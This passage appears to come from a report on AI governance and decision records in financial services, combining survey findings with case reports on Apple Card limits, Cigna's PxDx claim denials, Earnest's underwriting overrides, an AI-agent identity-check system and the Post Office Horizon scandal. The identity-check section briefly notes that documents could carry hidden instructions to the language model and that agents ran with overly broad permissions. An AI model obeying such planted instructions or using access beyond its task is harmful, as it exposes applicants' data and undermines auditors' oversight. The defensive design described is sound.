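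In 2024, 84% of firms had a person accountable for their approach to AI, and 72% said executive leadership was accountable for it, according to Regulation Tomorrow. In 2026, 94% of firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. The most common difficulty, selected by 54% of respondents, was applying model risk principles to vendors' models.

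The share of systems rated high-materiality fell from 16% to 7%, but Wraight notes that their number rose, so the total number of reported systems must have more than doubled. Many of the additions were probably low-stakes tools for staff, but firms rate their own systems and may have rated some too low. The percentages for systems also mostly describe large firms, because the ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of the total.

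Estimates of AI use among insurers depend heavily on the survey question. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, reported in 2024 that 50% of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers used AI. US state insurance regulators had earlier reported 88% for car insurers, but that figure included companies that only planned to use or explore AI.

### Why good answers can mislead

A survey can give too favourable a picture even when firms answer truthfully. Suppose the example bank had completed one the week before the freelance designer applied. It would have reported that it had an AI policy, that the head of cards was accountable for the language model, and that it made no autonomous decisions, since a credit officer approved every limit. These answers would all have been true, but they would not have shown that the model was already reading invoices that nobody had approved it to read.

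Respondents were asked whether a control existed, not whether it worked. They may also have been reluctant to admit weaknesses to their regulators, even though *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) presented the results anonymously and in aggregate. The person completing the form could report only the systems they knew about, and respondents in 2024 expected "hidden" models to be one of the fastest-growing risks.

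Firms' admissions of weakness deserve more weight than their claims of strength. Firms had little to gain from saying that they lacked deep knowledge of vendors' systems or did not monitor regularly, so the true share with these weaknesses is unlikely to be lower than reported and may be higher.

### Where the surveys and field studies disagree

The survey and field evidence on bought systems is consistent. Financial firms say they rely on vendors' assurances, and the sepsis model shows that a vendor's figure can fail to hold at the buyer's site. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without validating them internally. Britain's new oversight of four large cloud suppliers will not fill this gap, because it covers the resilience of their services and leaves financial firms responsible for their own due diligence.

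The findings on governance conflict. Nearly every firm in the 2026 survey had a policy, and most firms in 2024 could name an accountable person, but investigators in New York found few posted audits and poor enforcement. A week before the survey results, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) set out examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from the FCA's supervision of firms. A press alert reproduced in Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) summarised the paper's findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The alert was written to attract journalists and may exaggerate, but a firm can easily name an accountable person and still have unclear accountability, for instance if that person does not know which systems are running.

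The field studies cover hospitals and employers, while the surveys cover financial firms, many of which have had model risk teams for years, so the contrast between them does not measure how much banks overstate their controls. Banks may have better controls. The regulators could check the survey answers by visiting a random sample of the firms that responded, picking one high-materiality system at each and asking for the latest validation report, the current approval and the full record of one randomly chosen decision. If 94% of firms have a policy but only half can produce the three documents within a week, the regulators will know how far to trust the next survey.

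## Case reports: what the records showed when decisions were questioned

In several disputes over automated decisions, a regulator, a court or an internal auditor asked how a decision was made, and the firm had to answer from the records it had kept.

### Credit limits on the Apple Card

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Goldman Sachs was responsible for the credit policy and the lending decisions. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. A co-founder of Apple then reported a similar gap. Within days the bank looked at both couples' files again and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

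The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated whether the bank that issued Apple Card had discriminated against women. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), investigators reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed witnesses and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. They used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the Department found no unlawful discrimination, deliberate or not.

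For each person who had complained to the Department, the bank also identified the factors behind its decision, such as income, existing debt and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage. The Department does not mention anyone signing off individual credit limits, and Apple advertised that people could start using the card within minutes of applying.

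The records were therefore good enough for a regulator, but customers got no explanation from them. Under Regulation B, the bank had no duty to explain a low limit that a customer had accepted. The bank also made customers wait six months before they could appeal, a rule it dropped after the complaints. The Department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

The Department notes that credit histories can reflect past discrimination, but its finding on discrimination compares people with equivalent histories and so leaves that effect out. The Department also does not explain how it established applicants' sex. American lenders generally may not ask card applicants their sex, so analysts often have to estimate it from first names. The Department does not explain why the bank raised the two women's limits either. If the original limits followed the credit policy, the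 increases were exceptions to it, and the audit trail should show the reason for each and who approved it.

### Signatures on insurance denials

In many US states, a doctor employed by the insurer must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The insurer Cigna refused to pay, in a letter signed by one of its medical directors. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reviewed internal records showing that the same director had refused roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

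Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

PxDx compares the codes on a claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers each test necessary. The software does not use machine learning. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that medical directors then signed the refusals in batches without opening any patient files.

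Cigna disputes this account. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes a simple code-matching process that covers about 50 low-cost procedures, uses no algorithms or AI, and pays 94% of claims automatically. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* reports the company's position that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

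Cigna's percentage and ProPublica's count could both be right. If the 300,000 refusals were the remaining 6%, the software handled about 5 million claims in those two months. Neither shows how often a doctor looked at a mismatched claim and decided to pay it, which would be good evidence of whether the doctors were exercising any judgment.

Even a complete, intact log with a genuine signature from an authorised doctor on every refusal would not have settled the dispute, because it would have proved only that the doctor submitted the batch. The time spent per case and the monthly scorecards on which Cigna counted each director's PxDx cases revealed more about the work itself. A field showing whether the doctor had opened the patient's file would have been even more direct evidence.

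Cigna also had records of how it decided what to put on the list. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage, which it had been paying for without review. In a presentation, the company estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 additional refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, while creating "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. The figures ProPublica reports from the presentation cover savings and refusals, but not how many of the refused patients would have needed the test, so they could support a release sign-off on cost but not on accuracy.

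Appeals are a weak substitute for that missing measurement. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal of van Terheyden's claim because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal. If 30,000 of the 300,000 refusals were wrong and 5% of those patients appealed, appeals would reveal at most 1,500 of the errors.

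A doctor who reads the file can catch errors earlier, if managers allow the time. For *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) interviewed Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director who found files with the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day said that managers cared more about speed than about correcting these errors and threatened to fire her. This is one former employee's account, but it fits the reviewer experiments in which people detected fewer failures when their workload was heavier.

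Congressional committees opened inquiries after the first ProPublica article, according to HealthLeaders, and patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. The patients' health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using PxDx. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He let part of the lawsuit continue, but ruled only on whether the patients had made a plausible legal claim, not on whether their account was true.

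The judge dismissed three of the six plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their claims. One was the lead plaintiff, who had sued over an ultrasound (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). These patients apparently could not tell from Cigna's refusals which process Cigna had used.

In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary, but denied that it was an "algorithm". Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The filing proposed that the plaintiffs ask on 29 October to represent other patients as a class, and that arguments on that request continue until March 2027. The schedule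 then in force set the trial for 30 November 2027. At the time of the filing, the court had not decided whether Cigna's reviews were lawful.

### Overrides without reasons at a student lender

Cigna had signatures but little evidence of judgment. At the student lender Earnest, staff allegedly exercised a great deal of judgment and recorded little of it. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) made the case public on 10 July. Earnest denies the allegations, and the settlement is not an admission.

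Earnest used models to recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate. Its written policies required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception. In the *Assurance of Discontinuance* that settled the case, the Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that individual underwriters could in practice override the models until 2018, for example by offering better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest had no established practice for recording these exceptions.

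Investigators could still reconstruct some of what happened from policies, internal chats and the design of the lender's database. They found messages in which underwriters were unsure whether to approve an application or discussed their own biases. They also found that applicants in similar financial circumstances had received different outcomes. Without recorded reasons, nobody could reliably tell justified exceptions from arbitrary ones.

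Unrecorded judgments can also affect later models. The Attorney General alleges that Earnest designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate its earlier decisions on refinancing. A model built this way can repeat the effects of the old overrides even though the reasons for them were lost.

The refusal notices had a different fault, in that they could give the wrong reason. Employees who declined an application chose the reasons from a drop-down menu, which at various times left out factors that the models used, such as the loan default rate at the applicant's school. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another. When a later model failed to generate a reason automatically, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had refused the applicant, but could not see how it had reached that decision. An auditor who checked only that each notice contained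 a reason would have found nothing wrong.

Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive a written certification that each new lending criterion complied with fair lending policy. The Attorney General alleges that no employee ever sent one, and that Earnest never tested its models for unequal effects on protected groups. Earnest could easily have noticed the missing certifications without a more detailed log, but it needed someone to block each new criterion until its certification arrived.

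Under the settlement, Earnest must pay $2.5 million, set up an internal oversight team with a named chairperson, and stop using the school default rate in its models. It must also keep these records:

| Record | What it must contain |
|---|---|
| Model inventory, updated at least yearly | Training algorithms and data, parameters, dates in use, fair lending test results |
| Inventory of automatic refusal rules | Factors and thresholds, periods in use, fair lending test results |
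| Data on each application | Inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used it, the decision, any price offered and the loan's later repayment history |
| Documentation of decisions | Every algorithmic and human underwriting decision, kept for at least four years |

Earnest must also be able to check the accuracy of every reason on every refusal notice. The retention period is nearly twice the 25 months that Regulation B requires. The inventory dates, together with the application data, would show which model assessed an applicant and which rules were in force. Earnest must give the Attorney General the underlying data on request and file an initial compliance report, followed by one every year for three years, but the settlement does not require tamper-evident storage.

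### An identity-check system under internal audit

Banks and other lenders must check who their customers are, a process called Know Your Customer. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe a system of AI agents they deployed to do this for an American consumer credit product. Staff had handled about 100 cases a day, and the median case took two to three days. The agents resolved about four in five cases the same day and sent the rest to human reviewers, who finished within a week.

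The deploying institution's records are confidential, so outsiders cannot check these figures. Guda and colleagues also do not report how many identity decisions were wrong before or after the change. Their account is more useful for what went wrong with the records, which they reduce to five rules:

| Rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Every action carries the same case number | Auditors could not connect tool logs to individual applicants |
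| An agent can use only the tools its task requires | Agents ran under accounts with broad permissions that no job role justified |
| Every policy-based step uses the current, approved policy | Agents applied a superseded policy |
| Only extracted fields, without personal details, reach the language model | Documents could expose private data or contain hidden instructions to the model |
| The case number alone is enough to retrieve the full basis of a decision | Refused applicants are entitled to accurate reasons |

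The system had logged its document checks and policy searches well enough for engineers to find faults, but auditors could not look up the entries for an applicant's case by its number. The team made every tool require a case number, which meant changing and retesting tools already in use. After that, internal auditors could reconstruct the full chain of steps for any case.

The outdated policy caused a more serious failure. The compliance team had removed an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. The new document reached the system automatically, but nobody had yet approved it for use, so the agents kept following the old version and put those applicants through the extra check. Internal auditors found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed.

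Guda and colleagues contradict themselves about what caused the delay. They attribute it in one passage to a human sign-off step that was already in place, but in another they describe that step as a remedy the team introduced afterwards. Either way, recording the policy version in each case would not have raised an alarm by itself, because the old version was still marked as approved. Software would have had to compare the recorded version with the compliance team's own list. Guda and colleagues propose sending affected cases to a person whenever a newer version has arrived but still awaits approval.

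The third negative result concerns applicants who never became cases. About one in nine had only one working contact channel, such as a mobile phone but no email address. The product's security rules required two, so the system could not process these applicants, and the team decided that a separate route would cost too much. Out of 900 applicants, that excludes 100. If 80% of the other 800 get a same-day result, that is 640 people, or 71% of everyone who applied. An audit that examined only case records would miss the excluded applicants because they have none.

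Guda and colleagues also prove that a program can decide from a case's records whether the five rules held, under stated assumptions, such as that every tool call goes through the program that logs it. The proof does not cover whether the identity decision was correct, and they acknowledge that a case that can be fully reconstructed may still contain a wrong decision.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

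Horizon, the accounting system Fujitsu built for the British Post Office, is the clearest example of what can happen when courts trust a computer's records and the people affected cannot examine them, although the system used no machine learning. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon to calculate how much cash each branch should hold. If the system showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally demanded the money from the person running the branch.

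Branch managers had to confirm the accounts at the end of each period to keep trading. Prosecutors later treated some of these confirmations as evidence of false accounting. In a 2007 civil case, the High Court held that Lee Castleton, who had signed the accounts of a branch in Yorkshire, had to prove them wrong. Castleton had repeatedly called the helpline about unexplained losses, but he lost the case and owed the Post Office about £26,000 for the shortfall and £321,000 in legal costs.

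The law also made such claims hard to contest in criminal cases. Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer was operating properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and some went to prison.

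Fujitsu held much of the evidence against Horizon's figures, but the branch managers did not have it. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors and an archive of detailed transaction data. In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the manager's knowledge. When the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, it found that the Post Office had often prosecuted people without obtaining the archived data. Parliament overturned hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024, and in January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

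The presumption would be even less useful for a language model. "Working properly" has a clear meaning for an accounting program, because a faulty one departs from its specification. But the example bank's model misread the designer's income while working normally, so showing that it ran without a fault would not make the $2,400 figure any more likely to be correct.

### What better records would have changed

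With a fuller decision record, someone who was looking would have seen some of these failures. Others were already visible to people who did not act on them or lacked the authority to act.

| Failure | Would a better decision record have exposed it? | What else it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Card customers got no explanation | No; the bank already held the reasons | Staff able to explain limits and reconsider them |
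| Cigna's doctors allegedly signed refusals without opening files | Yes, to outsiders; managers already tracked the volume | Time to review, and a manager willing to slow the process |
| Earnest's underwriters allegedly overrode models without recorded reasons | Yes | Enforcement of the existing approval policy |
| Identity-check agents used an outdated policy | Only if someone compared it with the compliance team's list | Authority to pause cases while approval was pending |
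| The identity-check system excluded one applicant in nine | No; they had no case record | A count at intake and a decision about what the firm owed them |
| Horizon showed false shortfalls | Partly; error logs and transaction data existed | Disclosure, and prosecutors willing to doubt the system |

Cigna and the Post Office had a financial reason not to look too closely, since each refusal saved money for Cigna or its clients and each recovered shortfall brought money to the Post Office. Better logging would have helped patients and branch managers mainly if they, or someone acting for them, could obtain the logs. New York's regulator could obtain such records from Goldman Sachs, but Castleton had no comparable way to find out what had happened inside Horizon.

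These cases are a selected sample, and the people who built the identity-check system chose what to publish about it. Quietly resolved complaints rarely become case reports, so the sample may make records look worse than they usually are. Unnoticed errors do not become case reports either, and poor records make errors more likely to go unnoticed.
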